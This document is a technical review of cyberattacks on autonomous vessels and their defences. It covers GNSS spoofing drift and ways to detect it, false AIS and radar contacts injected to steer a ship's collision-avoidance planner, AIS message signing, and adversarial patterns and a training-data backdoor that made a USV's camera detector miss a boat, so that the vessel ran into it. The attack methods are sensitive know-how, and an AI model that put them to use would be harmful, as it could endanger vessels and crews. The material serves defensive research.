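The weak point of this check is the current, because a speed log measures motion through the water and not the movement of the water itself. An error of 0.3 metres per second in the estimated current puts the predicted position 540 metres off after 30 minutes. To avoid constant false alarms where the current is this uncertain, the alarm threshold has to allow for that difference. A false drift of 0.3 metres per second then also goes undetected, and after 30 minutes the vessel is 540 metres off its track.

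Estimating the current on board can make this worse. Crews and navigation software usually estimate it by comparing the predicted position with GNSS. During a slow attack, this comparison shows a current that doesn't exist, and once the software includes that current in its next prediction, the two positions disagree less. An independent current forecast is safer. If the forecast were accurate to 0.1 metres per second, the threshold could be tighter, and the drift that could stay hidden for 30 minutes would fall to 180 metres.

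Water currents don't mislead inertial sensors, which respond to the vessel's actual acceleration, but the sensors' own errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error $a$ produces a position error of about $\frac{1}{2}at^2$. With an assumed error of 0.001 metres per second squared, that is 2 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. A false GNSS drift of 0.3 metres per second also reaches 180 metres in ten minutes, after which the inertial error is larger. Many systems continually correct their inertial sensors with GNSS, so a slow false drift also affects the predicted position. At least one prediction should therefore run for a while without GNSS corrections.

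### How well the check performs

Bhatti and Humphreys replaced the fixed threshold with one that accounts for how uncertain the prediction is. If $\nu$ is the difference between the GNSS position and the prediction, and $S$ is the covariance expected for that difference in normal conditions, the detector computes

$$q = \nu^T S^{-1} \nu$$

and raises an alarm when $q$ exceeds a limit $\lambda$. In normal conditions the chance of exceeding it in any one test is $e^{-\lambda/2}$. For one false alarm a month with a test every 30 minutes, $\lambda$ comes to about 14.5, which corresponds to a difference of 3.8 standard deviations.

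Their example values describe currents that typically vary by about 0.2 metres per second and change over a few minutes. Over 30 minutes, this variation makes the predicted position uncertain by about 160 metres. The 540-metre drift is then 3.4 standard deviations, just under the limit, so a single test would miss it more often than not. Real currents can hold steady for hours, and an unmodelled steady current would make the prediction even less certain.

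The time between tests also matters. If the tests are too frequent, each one measures only a small, unremarkable change, but if they are too far apart, the vessel may reach danger before the next one. Bhatti and Humphreys chose the interval that gave the best result against the worst drift rate in a plausible range, allowing one false alarm a month.

| Distance off track treated as dangerous | Chance that a worst-case drift reaches it undetected |
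|---|---|
| 400 m or less | over 90% |
| 3 km | about 67% |
| 7 km or more | near zero |

The check therefore protects a ship in the open ocean far better than one approaching a harbour. The best interval for the 3-kilometre case was about 100 minutes, which is far too long for a USV working near rocks.

They then ran the detector on the yacht's logs, testing every 250 seconds and treating 200 metres off track as dangerous. The yacht's speed log was broken, so they assumed a constant 15 knots. The detector missed the slow stage. In the fast stage, four of five runs raised an alarm before the yacht was 700 metres off track. The runs differed only in the timing of the tests.

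Bhatti and Humphreys do not give a single response time. Their planned drift rates imply that the slow stage took about 7 minutes and the fast stage just over 4, so the four successful alarms came roughly 7 to 11 minutes after the drift began. The fast stage was barely longer than the gap between two tests, which helps explain why the result depended on timing. Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector using only GNSS, compass and speed log could catch a subtle drift before the ship is in danger.

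### Capping the error with radar

A radar fix on charted objects, such as a headland or breakwater, measures the true position instead of predicting it. An unknown current doesn't affect the comparison, and the error doesn't accumulate from one fix to the next. If the system raises an alarm when GNSS and the radar fix differ by more than $\lambda_r$, a false drift at speed $b$ can stay just under that limit at one fix and grow until the next. The largest undetected offset is roughly

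$$\lambda_r + b\,T_f,$$

where $T_f$ is the time between fixes. Bhatti and Humphreys note that navigators working on paper take a fix at least every hour, and as often as every three minutes where the waters demand it. The table assumes an alarm limit of 150 metres.

| Time between radar fixes | Largest offset, drift of 0.3 m/s | Largest offset, drift of 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 204 m | 330 m |
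| 15 minutes | 420 m | 1,050 m |
| 60 minutes | 1,230 m | 3,750 m |

With a position fix every three minutes, a drift of 0.3 metres per second cannot take the vessel much more than 200 metres from its track, however long the attack lasts, whereas without fixes the offset could keep growing.

The 150-metre figure is optimistic in some places. A bearing error of one degree misplaces an object 5 kilometres away by 87 metres, and the tide moves the waterline that the radar detects. Bhatti and Humphreys found that radar echoes and charts often align so poorly, even in normal conditions, that many crews don't trust the comparison. Far from shore, radar may detect nothing to compare with the chart. Bhatti and Humphreys put the range at about 20 kilometres for lower-frequency radar and less for X-band, and a USV's low antenna reduces it further.

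Software can do the matching continuously. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) describes work by Han and colleagues that compares radar returns with an earlier radar map to keep error in the predicted position from growing. The matching must not depend on the position it is meant to check. If the software uses GNSS to decide which echo belongs to which charted object, a false position can make it match an echo to the wrong object. The Royal Majesty's crew made a similar mistake when they misidentified one buoy and disregarded the absence of another.

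*Drone Carrier* (2025) reports a more practical test near Abu Dhabi, in which a USV with every GPS antenna removed approached and docked with a target vessel in a 3-square-kilometre area containing seven other vessels. Docking depends mainly on the target's relative position, so the test is weaker evidence that a USV can follow a charted route without GNSS. Removing the antennas also simulates only a lost signal, so the test does not show how the USV would respond to a false one.

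### Other ways to verify or replace GNSS

Checks on the signal itself can catch a slow drift from the start because they don't depend on the size of the offset. A check that compares positions detects the drift only when the offset reaches the alarm limit. At 0.3 metres per second, reaching a 150-metre limit takes more than eight minutes. The speeds and costs below are judgements based on how each method works, not measurements.

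| Remedy | What it detects | How fast | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional or multiple antennas | Signals that all arrive from one direction, not from across the sky; some designs also suppress jamming | Seconds | Larger, more expensive hardware |
| Signal authentication | Satellite data without a valid digital signature | Usually under a few minutes | Needs a compatible receiver; does not stop jamming, and rebroadcast genuine signals may pass |
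| Radar matching | An offset larger than the radar and chart errors | At the next fix | Mostly software; needs charted objects in range |
| Seabed matching | A mismatch between measured and charted depths | Minutes or longer | Uses the echo sounder; needs good depth charts and an uneven seabed |
| Land-based radio | Disagreement between two radio positions | Seconds, within coverage | Public transmitters and a new receiver |
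| Other satellite signals | Disagreement between two satellite positions | Seconds | A new receiver; an adversary may falsify both signals |

Bhatti and Humphreys favour a two-antenna method that checks the directions the signals come from. They consider its extra size and cost acceptable on ships, though less so on small drones. A small USV falls in between, but the method addresses the slow drift that other checks miss, so it deserves priority over another ordinary receiver.

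Europe's Galileo satellites have offered free signed navigation data since July 2025, and a receiver can check the signature to confirm that the data came from the system's operator. The key that verifies each message arrives after the message, which causes a short delay. Signing gives little protection if the receiver falls back to unsigned signals whenever the signed ones disappear, because an adversary can jam the signed signals and then fake the unsigned ones.

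Land-based radio would provide an independent position over a wide area, but a shipowner can't install the transmitters. The MarRINav project (2022), funded by the European Space Agency, considered two such systems for the UK. One was eLoran, an improved version of an older long-range navigation system, and the other was R-Mode, which measures range from maritime radio signals. Fairbanks concluded in the project's results that stations in the UK alone could not cover every critical area. Covering all UK and Irish waters and the Channel approaches would also take three stations in France and one in Germany. He found that radar positioning could be accurate enough near the coast, but not at every critical location.

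London Economics estimated that the project's combined system would return 2.2 times its cost. The estimate assumes that a five-day GNSS outage is certain within ten years and counts only container shipping. R-Mode is also still in development. Telespazio (2025) reported on work towards receivers for it, and its signals need authentication too. In 2020, the MarRINav team thought a separate commercial satellite signal might help in the open ocean, but The Maritime Executive's *Study* noted that nobody had yet demonstrated its usefulness.

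Classification societies are starting to address equipment that detects GNSS jamming and spoofing. PortNews reports that Japan's ClassNK revised its safety guidelines on 20 October 2026 to cover ships with systems that detect this interference and warn the crew. On a vessel with no crew, the system has to send that warning to the planner.

### What protects a learned policy after training

In *A deep reinforcement learning framework for robust maritime collision avoidance*, Ding, Meng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy, the part of a program that chooses manoeuvres, to avoid other vessels while following the COLREGs. The policy improves by trial and error in simulation, guided by a numerical reward. During spoofing, the system compares the GPS position with an inertial estimate and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the two disagree. The researchers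 report that the vessel kept to safe paths in simulated attacks.

A simplified form of the penalised reward is

$$r' = r - w\,|p_{GPS} - p_{INS}|,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $w$ sets the size of the penalty and $p_{INS}$ is the inertial position. The adversary and the inertial sensor's errors largely determine the disagreement, and the vessel's manoeuvres barely change it. If every available manoeuvre incurs the same penalty, subtracting it doesn't change which one is best. The penalty can teach the policy something useful only if its choices affect the disagreement, for instance by letting it choose which position source to use.

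The reward also normally has no further effect once training ends. At sea, the policy chooses manoeuvres from its inputs alone, so it cannot detect a false GPS position if that is the only position it receives. It can respond to spoofing only if its inputs include the two positions or the disagreement between them, and if it learned in training what to do when they disagree.

Someone assessing such a system should ask which check runs at sea and what happens when it raises an alarm. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025), which deals with drones, separates navigation from spoofing detection. The navigation policy's reward covers collisions, closeness to obstacles and progress towards the goal, while a detector looks for spoofing in real time. This separation makes verification easier because a tester can measure the detector's missed and false alarms without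 retraining the policy. A detector that relies on inertial sensors still has the drift problem described above, and detecting abrupt changes to a false position wouldn't show that it can detect gradual ones.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

GNSS interference now affects large numbers of ships, especially around the Gulf.

| Period | Area | Reported count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weekend in June 2025 | Strait of Hormuz region | about 1,600 vessels | Windward |
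| 28 February 2026 | Waters of the UAE, Qatar, Oman and Iran | over 1,100 commercial ships | Windward |
| 28 February to 3 March 2026 | The Gulf region | 655 vessels, 1,735 events | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
| June 2026 | Strait of Hormuz | 970 ships a day | Lee Willcox-Jones, Satellite Applications Catapult |
| July to September 2026 | Worldwide | 124,235 vessels, 5,131 incidents a day | Windward |

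The June 2025 figure from Windward, a commercial maritime intelligence firm, comes from The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025), and Windward's worldwide figures come from PortNews. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) gives both counts from the start of the Iran war, and The National reported Willcox-Jones's figure from a UK parliamentary hearing. The two wartime counts differ widely though they cover much the same waters, so they're better evidence of the scale of jamming than of a trend. Responsibility for the jamming is also uncertain. The National treats Iran as the main source, while analysts cited in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* think other coastal states may have been involved.

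According to Lloyd's List Intelligence, the wartime events typically lasted three to four hours. If a vessel relied on its speed log and compass for that long, an error of 0.3 metres per second in its estimate of the current would put its predicted position off by 3 to 4 kilometres. An autonomous vessel working there needs some way to fix its position during an outage.

These counts are also a poor measure of slow drifts. Raymaker and colleagues identified 31 areas with persistent anomalies between November 2024 and February 2025, and found strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. Their method requires several affected ships, and it flags impossible speeds, positions on land and deviations of more than 5 kilometres from a predicted path. These are also the easiest anomalies for a consistency check to catch. The method would miss the 700-metre deviation in the yacht experiment.

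Spoofing probably contributed to the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that several tracking firms reached that view, although MSC had not publicly confirmed it. Schuler's (2025) *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* calls the interference jamming, but describes false signals that gave the crew a wrong position, which is spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues add strong, independent evidence of spoofing in the area. In January 2025, other ships there reported false tracks at the same latitude as the Antonia's, to the fifth decimal place. This evidence can't establish what the Antonia's crew saw or why they didn't catch the error.

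There is much weaker evidence that interference contributed to the collision of the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn off the UAE on 17 June 2025. Marine Link's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports the energy ministry's preliminary view that one vessel had misjudged its navigation, with no link drawn to interference. Lloyd's List reports that Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, also called it a navigational incident, and notes that the ship had experienced some AIS interference. Inside GNSS confirms that GPS interference was active in the area at the time. In The Maritime Executive's *Barstad*, Frontline's chief executive left the root cause open. Interference may have played a part, but the ships' presence in an affected area does not establish that.

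GPS interference is not always hostile. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages within an hour. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a container ship whose reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots and another vessel whose AIS went silent for nearly an hour. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause, and all the affected ships reached port safely. Goward heads a foundation that promotes resilient navigation, but the committee's minutes support the article's account.

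The ships in these three cases and the yacht in 2013 all had crews, so none of these incidents was an attack on an autonomous vessel. Off Long Beach, the crews noticed the problem in clear weather and reported it by radio. An uncrewed vessel would have to detect the same fault with its own checks, or send enough raw sensor data ashore for a remote operator to recognise it.

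## Detecting false ships on AIS and radar

An adversary can put a false ship into a vessel's AIS data, its radar picture or both. Unless an earlier check removes the false ship, a collision-avoidance program will give way to it as it would to a real one. This can steer the vessel into danger even when its own position fix is accurate.

### Why AIS accepts false ships

An AIS message carries no proof of who sent it. The receiver checks the message's format and checks for transmission errors. A false message can pass both checks because anyone can compute the error-check number from the message itself. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025) explains that any receiver within range then processes the message as if it came from a genuine sender.

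In 2014, researchers at the cybersecurity company Trend Micro published *Threats at Sea*, one of the first systematic evaluations of AIS security. It sorts the threats into spoofing, hijacking of genuine information, and disruption of the service. The researchers confirmed by experiment that both the AIS protocol and the software built around it had weaknesses. Their examples included an invented ship with a full set of details, a false distress beacon, and a false collision warning that could lead a crew to turn towards rocks or shallow water.

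AIS is still vulnerable to false reports. British Marine, reporting on an IMO sub-committee that agreed revised standards for AIS equipment, attributes this weakness to the system's open design and to equipment that anyone could buy. The main change since 2014 is that an autonomous navigation system may turn the vessel in response to a false collision warning without anyone checking it. Previously, an officer had to decide whether to act on the warning and could look out of the window first.

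### Steering a ship with an invented one

A false warning can make a ship turn, but the attacker may not control where the ship goes next. *Collision-avoidance capabilities reduction after a cyber-attack to the navigation sensors* (Longo, Martelli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an attacker could choose where the ship goes.

The simulated autonomous ship followed a straight 15-nautical-mile route. Its planner recalculated the route every 30 seconds and tried to stay about one nautical mile from other ships. It followed the COLREGs where it could, kept detours short, and avoided traffic by steering rather than slowing down. The attackers already had access to the network connecting the ship's navigation equipment, so they could add AIS reports of a ship that wasn't there.

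Besides network access, the attackers needed the ship's position, speed and planned route, all of which they could read on the same network, and a rough model of how the planner responds to traffic. The researchers built this model without needing the planner's code, by recording 100 simulated voyages without traffic and 1,000 with a ship approaching head-on. The recordings showed how closely the ship normally followed its planned route, how much room it gave other ships, and how far it would detour.

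In 96,780 simulated attacks, the ship's closest approach to the attackers' chosen point averaged 470 metres, with a standard deviation of 371 metres. The attack worked best at points where a genuine avoiding manoeuvre might have taken the ship, and in 23 of the zones tested the ship came within about 100 metres of the chosen point. The attack could not steer the ship to points far from the route, because the planner favoured short detours that kept the ship within about 3 kilometres of its original line.

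Longo, Martelli and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial waypoint injection attacks on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) collision avoidance*, extended the method to three kinds of encounter, and the mean miss distance was 133 metres. That is less than the length of the Hokuren Maru No. 2, the Japanese cargo ship described earlier. In each encounter, the COLREGs give the attacker a different way to move the ship:

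| Invented encounter | What the COLREGs require of the real ship |
|---|---|
| Head-on | Turn to starboard |
| Crossing, with the invented ship to starboard | Give way, if possible without passing ahead |
| Overtaking a slower invented ship | Keep clear of it |

The 2022 study attributed some of its misses to a model trained only on head-on encounters, so the wider range of encounters probably explains part of the improvement. The 133 metres is an average over all the simulations, so it does not show which encounter gives the attacker the most control.

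Both studies used simulations, and the 2022 planner was designed for open water. A planner that treats charted shoals as obstacles should reject a route across them, even to avoid another ship. Uncharted hazards are therefore the greater danger. Longo and colleagues suggest that an attacker might lure a ship towards a minefield, into waters where pirates could seize it, or into a prohibited area. An attacker outside the ship could send the planner the same kind of false report by radio, but could not read the planned route. The researchers warn that publicly available tracking data could partly make up for not seeing the route.

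One proposed defence combines AIS with radar, cameras and lidar, and adds tools that detect tampering with sensors or data early. Comparing AIS with other sensors helps only if the attacker can't falsify those sensors just as easily. That may not be true of radar, because on many ships its data travel over the same network as AIS reports.

### Would random manoeuvres help?

The attack works because the planner responds to the same situation in much the same way each time. If $x$ is the ship's own position and motion and $o$ is the reported contact, the planner computes a route

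$$w = f(x, o).$$

An attacker who can approximate $f$ can look for a false contact that produces the route they want. Keeping the software secret is a weak defence, since the researchers estimated its behaviour just by watching the ship.

Choosing the direction of a turn at random, as a defence against false ships, would endanger real traffic. If two ships meet head-on and each picks port or starboard at random, half the time they will turn toward the same side. The COLREGs prevent this by requiring both to turn to starboard. A stand-on vessel has even less freedom, because it must at first hold its course and speed.

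The size of the turn is better to randomise. The rules allow any size, provided that the turn is early and large enough for the other vessel to notice. If the planner picks a random angle between 30 and 60 degrees and holds the new course for 2,000 metres, the ship ends up between 1,000 and 1,730 metres to the side of its old line, with a standard deviation of about 210 metres. This would disrupt an attack that depends on an accuracy of 133 metres. But the ship still goes at least a kilometre out of its way unnecessarily, and the variation would do little to stop an attacker aiming for a large prohibited area. An attacker who sees which angle the ship has chosen could also correct for it with another false contact.

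Changing the angle repeatedly during the turn would make the ship harder for an attacker to steer, but it would also produce the series of small alterations that the COLREGs warn against. Random turns therefore add a little protection at best. Checking whether a contact is real before the planner responds to it is a stronger defence.

### False echoes and false radar data

A vessel can check AIS reports against its own radar measurements, but an adversary can falsify those too, either by sending false echoes to the antenna through the air or by inserting false data on the ship's network between the antenna and the display. These two attacks need different defences.

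A radar calculates range from the delay $\tau$ between sending a pulse and receiving its echo:

$$R = \frac{c\,\tau}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A false pulse that arrives after the right delay therefore looks like an object at that range. The antenna receives mainly from the direction it faces, so the false object normally appears on the transmitter's bearing, although a strong signal can leak in from other directions.

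A device that replies to each radar pulse can only make false objects appear farther away than itself, because its reply can't reach the radar before a real echo from its own position would. To make a false object appear closer, it has to predict when the next pulse will arrive. A radar can prevent this by randomly varying the interval between pulses, which is safe because no other ship relies on their timing.

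An attacker who inserts false data on the ship's network avoids all these limits. On many modern ships, the antenna unit sends the radar picture to the display as a stream of digital messages. Longo, Russo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attacking (and Defending) the Maritime Radar System* that the common format for these messages has no authentication or encryption, so any device on the network can send data that the display accepts as coming from the antenna. They assumed that the network had no internet connection and that malicious software had reached it during maintenance, through a supplier or on a USB drive.

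They tested three attacks 25 times each, using a simulated ship and antenna but a real commercial radar display.

| Attack | Length of each run | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the picture with echoes | 1 minute | The radar lost a target or calculated an impossible motion |
| Add a false ship | 2 minutes | The time to its closest approach fell to the collision-alarm limit |
| Make a real ship appear to move differently | 10 minutes | A ship that posed a danger appeared to be moving away |

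Every run succeeded. In the 50 runs with a false or altered ship, the radar's estimate of the ship's speed was always within 0.5 knots of what the attackers intended. Its estimate of the course was within 1 degree of the intended course in 29 runs and within 10 degrees in all 50. The false data never exceeded about 1.1 percent of the normal radar traffic, so a monitor that looks only for a surge in traffic could easily miss it. The software also produced matching AIS reports, so agreement between AIS and radar would not be evidence that the ship was real.

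These results describe what the radar calculated. No crew or autonomous system was there to respond, so the tests don't show how often the attacks would change a ship's course.

The display should have prevented the attackers from erasing a real ship. The radar standards require a display to add new echoes to recent ones for the same direction, so false data can create objects but not remove them. The commercial display did this with ordinary data, but it replaced the old echoes when it received an unusual but valid message. Other displays may respond differently. A buyer should ask the manufacturer to demonstrate how the display handles valid but unusual data and data that break the format.

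### How the radar detector works

Longo and colleagues also built a detector that connects to the existing network without changes to other equipment. It first observes the radar traffic to learn what is normal, then applies six rules:

- Two message fields that normally hold a constant value must not change.
- Message numbers must keep rising.
- The antenna must rotate steadily from one message to the next, within each turn, and from one turn to the next, with a separate rule for each.

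False messages tend to break these rules because the real antenna is still transmitting, and its messages conflict with the false ones. The researchers report that the rules detected all the attacks with high accuracy and needed little computing power.

The detector checks the information attached to each message but does not check the radar picture. A false echo that arrives through the air would pass all six rules because genuine antenna messages carry it into the network. Software that had taken over the antenna unit could probably pass them too, by adding the false ship to the only message stream.

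The runs were also too short to show how many false alarms the detector would raise on a long voyage. The researchers give the example of a rule with limits of three standard deviations. Such a rule would raise about four false alarms an hour if normal variation followed a bell curve and the detector tested one value per turn of an antenna rotating 24 times a minute. Real antennas may vary more or less than this assumes. Anyone assessing such a detector should ask for weeks of results from a working ship.

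### Checking one source at a time

The network rules can't detect a ship that was false before its data reached the network. To detect one, the system has to check whether the contact behaves like a ship and whether its signal comes from the right place. The limits below are illustrative, and a designer would have to set the actual limits from recorded traffic.

**Speed and turn rate.** If a contact is at $p_1$ with heading $\psi_1$ at time $t_1$, and at $p_2$ with heading $\psi_2$ at time $t_2$, a basic test is

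$$\frac{|p_2 - p_1| - 2\epsilon}{t_2 - t_1} \leq v_{max}, \qquad \frac{|\psi_2 - \psi_1|}{t_2 - t_1} \leq \omega_{max},$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for the error in each position. A 200-metre cargo ship that reports 15 knots and a turn of 5 degrees a second would be following a circle with a radius of 88 metres, less than half its own length. Two reports are enough to reject it.

This check catches only false ships that move unrealistically. Longo and colleagues gave the false ship in their 2022 simulations the same turning ability as the real one, and the radar study also limited how quickly its false ship could turn and accelerate. An attacker can also claim a ship type with looser limits on movement, because AIS verifies neither the ship type nor the position in a message.

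A continuity check flags contacts that first appear at close range. A ship on the open sea normally appears at the edge of AIS range and comes closer gradually, so one that first appears 2 miles ahead is suspicious. However, it may be a real boat that has just left a harbour or whose crew has just switched on the transmitter. The check should therefore lower the system's confidence in the contact without deleting it.

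Checking the speed implied by successive AIS reports is more decisive when someone falsifies the reports of a real ship, because the real ship keeps transmitting and its reported position jumps back and forth. If two reports under the same identity are 500 metres and 2 seconds apart, the implied speed is 250 metres per second. A system that stores only the latest report discards this evidence.

An attacker can pass the continuity check by making the false ship first appear at long range. With an AIS range of 20 nautical miles and a closing speed of 30 knots, the approach takes 40 minutes. The attacker has to keep the deception consistent for that whole time, which gives the other checks longer to detect a mistake.

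Radar offers less warning. The ship radars described in the 2023 study acquire a target after it appears in 5 of 10 consecutive scans, which filters out brief false echoes. At 24 turns a minute, the fifth appearance comes about 10 seconds after the first, even if the object is visible on every scan. The fast USV in the earlier example had only about 14 seconds from detection to collision.

A receiver with several antennas can estimate the direction an AIS signal comes from and compare it with the position in the message. If the estimated bearing is off by 5 degrees, this check can't detect a sideways error of less than about 800 metres in the reported position of a ship 5 nautical miles away. It also can't detect a false ship reported on the same bearing as the transmitter.

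Signal strength can help check a ship's reported distance. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so a ship's signal should become about 16 times as strong as it approaches from 8 miles to 2. A transmitter at a fixed distance would not produce that change unless the attacker imitated it. A single strength measurement is much less useful because real ships have different transmitters and antenna heights. If these differences change received power by a factor of six, a distance estimated from strength alone could be wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

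A false AIS report inserted on the ship's network has no corresponding radio signal. If the AIS receiver keeps a protected record of what it received by radio, the navigation system can look for reports on the network that are missing from that record. This check could have exposed the invented ship in the 2022 simulations. The radar detector does a similar job for the radar stream. Neither can detect a false signal that arrived through the antenna, so a designer also needs the checks on motion and direction.

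Cybersecurity rules for ships may eventually make such measures more common. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), IMO has approved a road map for a Maritime Cyber Code, but the code will be voluntary, and a working group is due to meet in 2027.

### Signing AIS messages

Authentication gives AIS messages the proof of identity they lack. The sender uses a private key to compute a digital signature for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The signature should also cover the time of transmission, so that an attacker can't record a genuine message and later pass it off as new.

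*Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes a live trial of this method that the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland ran in September 2024. The VHF data exchange system, or VDES, adds data channels to AIS. From a laboratory beside the port of Felixstowe, the team sent an ordinary AIS message, then sent its signature on one of the added channels.

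The message described a virtual buoy, a navigation mark that exists only on electronic displays, so radar and cameras can't verify it. Direction finding doesn't help either, because the receiving ship doesn't normally know where the genuine transmitter is. The genuine message marked safe water north of the buoy, and the team then sent an unsigned forgery that marked it to the south.

The receiving ship's chart display accepted the forgery and replaced the correct mark with the wrong one. A test system on the same ship verified the signed message, rejected the forgery and kept the correct mark. The ship's existing equipment still displayed the genuine message but couldn't read its separate signature. According to the lighthouse authorities, this was true of all ships at the time.

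A valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't make the contents true. A ship with a spoofed GNSS position would sign the wrong position, and a hostile crew with a valid key could sign a false report. Checking the signature in the receiver also doesn't protect against malicious software that changes the report on its way to the planner. The planner has to check the signature itself, or the link between the receiver and the planner needs its own protection.

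Missing signatures are hard to interpret while most ships don't sign. Suppose a fraction $q$ of contacts are false, a fraction $s$ of honest ships sign, and forgers never can. The probability that an unsigned contact is false is then

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-s)}.$$

If one contact in 1,000 is false and 10 percent of honest ships sign their AIS messages, an unsigned contact has a 0.11 percent chance of being false, barely higher than the 0.1 percent for any contact. If 99 percent sign, the chance rises to 9 percent. Even then, most unsigned contacts are real, so a vessel can't safely ignore them.

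### What IMO's new rules change

In May 2026, IMO adopted amendments that let ships carry VDES in place of separate AIS equipment. The amendments are due to take effect on 1 January 2028, unless enough governments object before July 2027. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contains the text of the amendments and a performance standard for VDES equipment.

The standard states that VDES should be able to verify digital signatures and authenticate AIS messages. However, it doesn't require ships to sign their reports, and it doesn't specify a signing method or how receivers should handle unsigned reports. A vessel could therefore carry VDES and still receive almost no reports that it can verify.

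VDES authentication was still under development in 2025. The *Report on the Seminar on VDES* (2025) from IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation, refers to forthcoming guidelines on authentication. The lighthouse authorities expected one of these guidelines in June 2025, with virtual buoys as a main use. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* proposes digital signatures where the radio channels have enough capacity, and a lighter method for broadcasts from shore stations in busy areas. In the lighter method, the key for checking a message arrives after the message, as with Galileo's signed data. This short delay matters less for a virtual buoy that stays in one place than for a boat about to cross the vessel's path.

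Older AIS equipment could remain in use for decades. DNV confirms that carrying VDES is voluntary, and the amendments set no end date for AIS. Even ships that switch will continue to send ordinary AIS reports, because AIS is one of the four components of VDES. Many small USVs fall below the size at which ships must carry either system, so their designers can fit VDES early. The first benefit of VDES will probably be protection against false virtual buoys, since a few shore authorities can start signing genuine ones long before most ships sign their own positions.

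## Protecting camera-based detection

A camera can help expose the false ships described above, but the planner cannot use its images until a learned detector has found the vessels in them. An adversary can mislead this detector even when the camera works perfectly.

### How a detector finds a vessel

The detector receives an image as a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using weights that it learned from thousands of labelled pictures. It produces a large set of candidate boxes, each with a class, such as "boat" or "buoy", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, and where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. The score reflects how strongly the picture resembles the training examples,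 so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90 percent chance that the boat is real.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a learned model misreads it. For small alterations, the change in a box's score is roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$ and $g_i$ is how strongly the score responds to that value. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out. An adversary chooses the sign of every change so that they all push the score the same way. If a million pixel values have equal influence, the chosen changes move the score about 1,000 times as far as typical random changes of the same size. The approximation fails for large changes, but it explains how a picture can look the same to a person and produce a different result.

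An adversary can use this to hide a real vessel by pushing its score below the threshold, or to create a false one by pushing the score for a patch of empty water above it. They can also raise the score of the wrong class. For collision avoidance, hiding a vessel is usually the most dangerous of these attacks. A misclassified vessel is still an obstacle, but its class can affect who gives way, because the COLREGs require a power-driven vessel to keep clear of sailing and fishing vessels.

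### Where the changes enter

To change the digital image, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the detector. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) points out that an attacker with that access could probably take control of the vessel in simpler ways. The attacker would also have to compute new changes fast enough to keep up with the video, which can run at 60 frames a second.

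An attacker can try to fool the detector without access to the vessel by placing a printed pattern on a hull or buoy in the camera's view. The pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light, and through a wet lens. An attacker who can alter the detector's training pictures can instead train it to respond wrongly to a pattern that only they know about. This is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

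### The Plymouth tests

Walter and colleagues tested these attacks on the camera system of Bauza, an experimental USV operated by the University of Plymouth. The detector normally marks objects on the remote operator's screen. If the radio link fails, the USV relies on the detector instead. It continues its mission as long as the detector reports no objects, and otherwise stops and waits for the link to return. An attack that hides a vessel from the detector therefore keeps the USV moving towards that vessel, while an attack that makes the detector report a nonexistent vessel stops the USV.

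The researchers planted the backdoor by altering the training data. At sea, the model behaved normally until a printed trigger came into view. It then immediately misread the vessel displaying the trigger, even from a considerable distance, and the USV ran into that vessel. For the riskier tests, the researchers used Yellow Tin, a much smaller boat with the same detector, and kept the throttle under manual control. The tests prove that the attack can work, but the paper gives no success rate.

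This attack also required access to the training files. A buyer could easily miss it because ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger. The team built a program to find poisoned pictures in a training set. Of the pictures it flagged, 88 percent were poisoned, but it missed 29 percent of the poisoned ones. The program can therefore guide a manual inspection, but it can't certify a training set as clean.

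The other attacks were digital only. Small pixel changes cut the detector's confidence in a boat from 0.82 to below the threshold of 0.3. In another picture, taken in rain and difficult light, the detector gave a vessel a score of 0.57. After the researchers digitally added a pattern to the wheelhouse, the detector missed the vessel. They consider printed patterns one of the most likely threats to the USV, but they did not print this one and test it at sea.

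Earlier researchers fooled models by changing a single pixel in small, low-resolution pictures that the models only had to classify as a whole. The method worked less well on pictures from Bauza's high-resolution cameras, where changing 50 pixels had only limited success. At sea, the position of the sun affected both normal detection and the backdoor, and salt on the camera housing and water droplets weakened both. Laboratory tests therefore can't replace sea trials, whether an attack succeeds or fails in the laboratory.

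### Patterns on hulls and poisoned pictures of small craft

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) reports more precise success rates from a study of shore cameras that watch for hostile USVs. Reifschneider digitally added patterns to pictures of USVs, using only colours that a printer can reproduce, and varied how much the attacker knew about the detector. Without a pattern, the three detectors found 91 to 96 percent of the USVs.

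| What the attacker knew | Vessels hidden |
|---|---|
| The exact detector | 18–23% |
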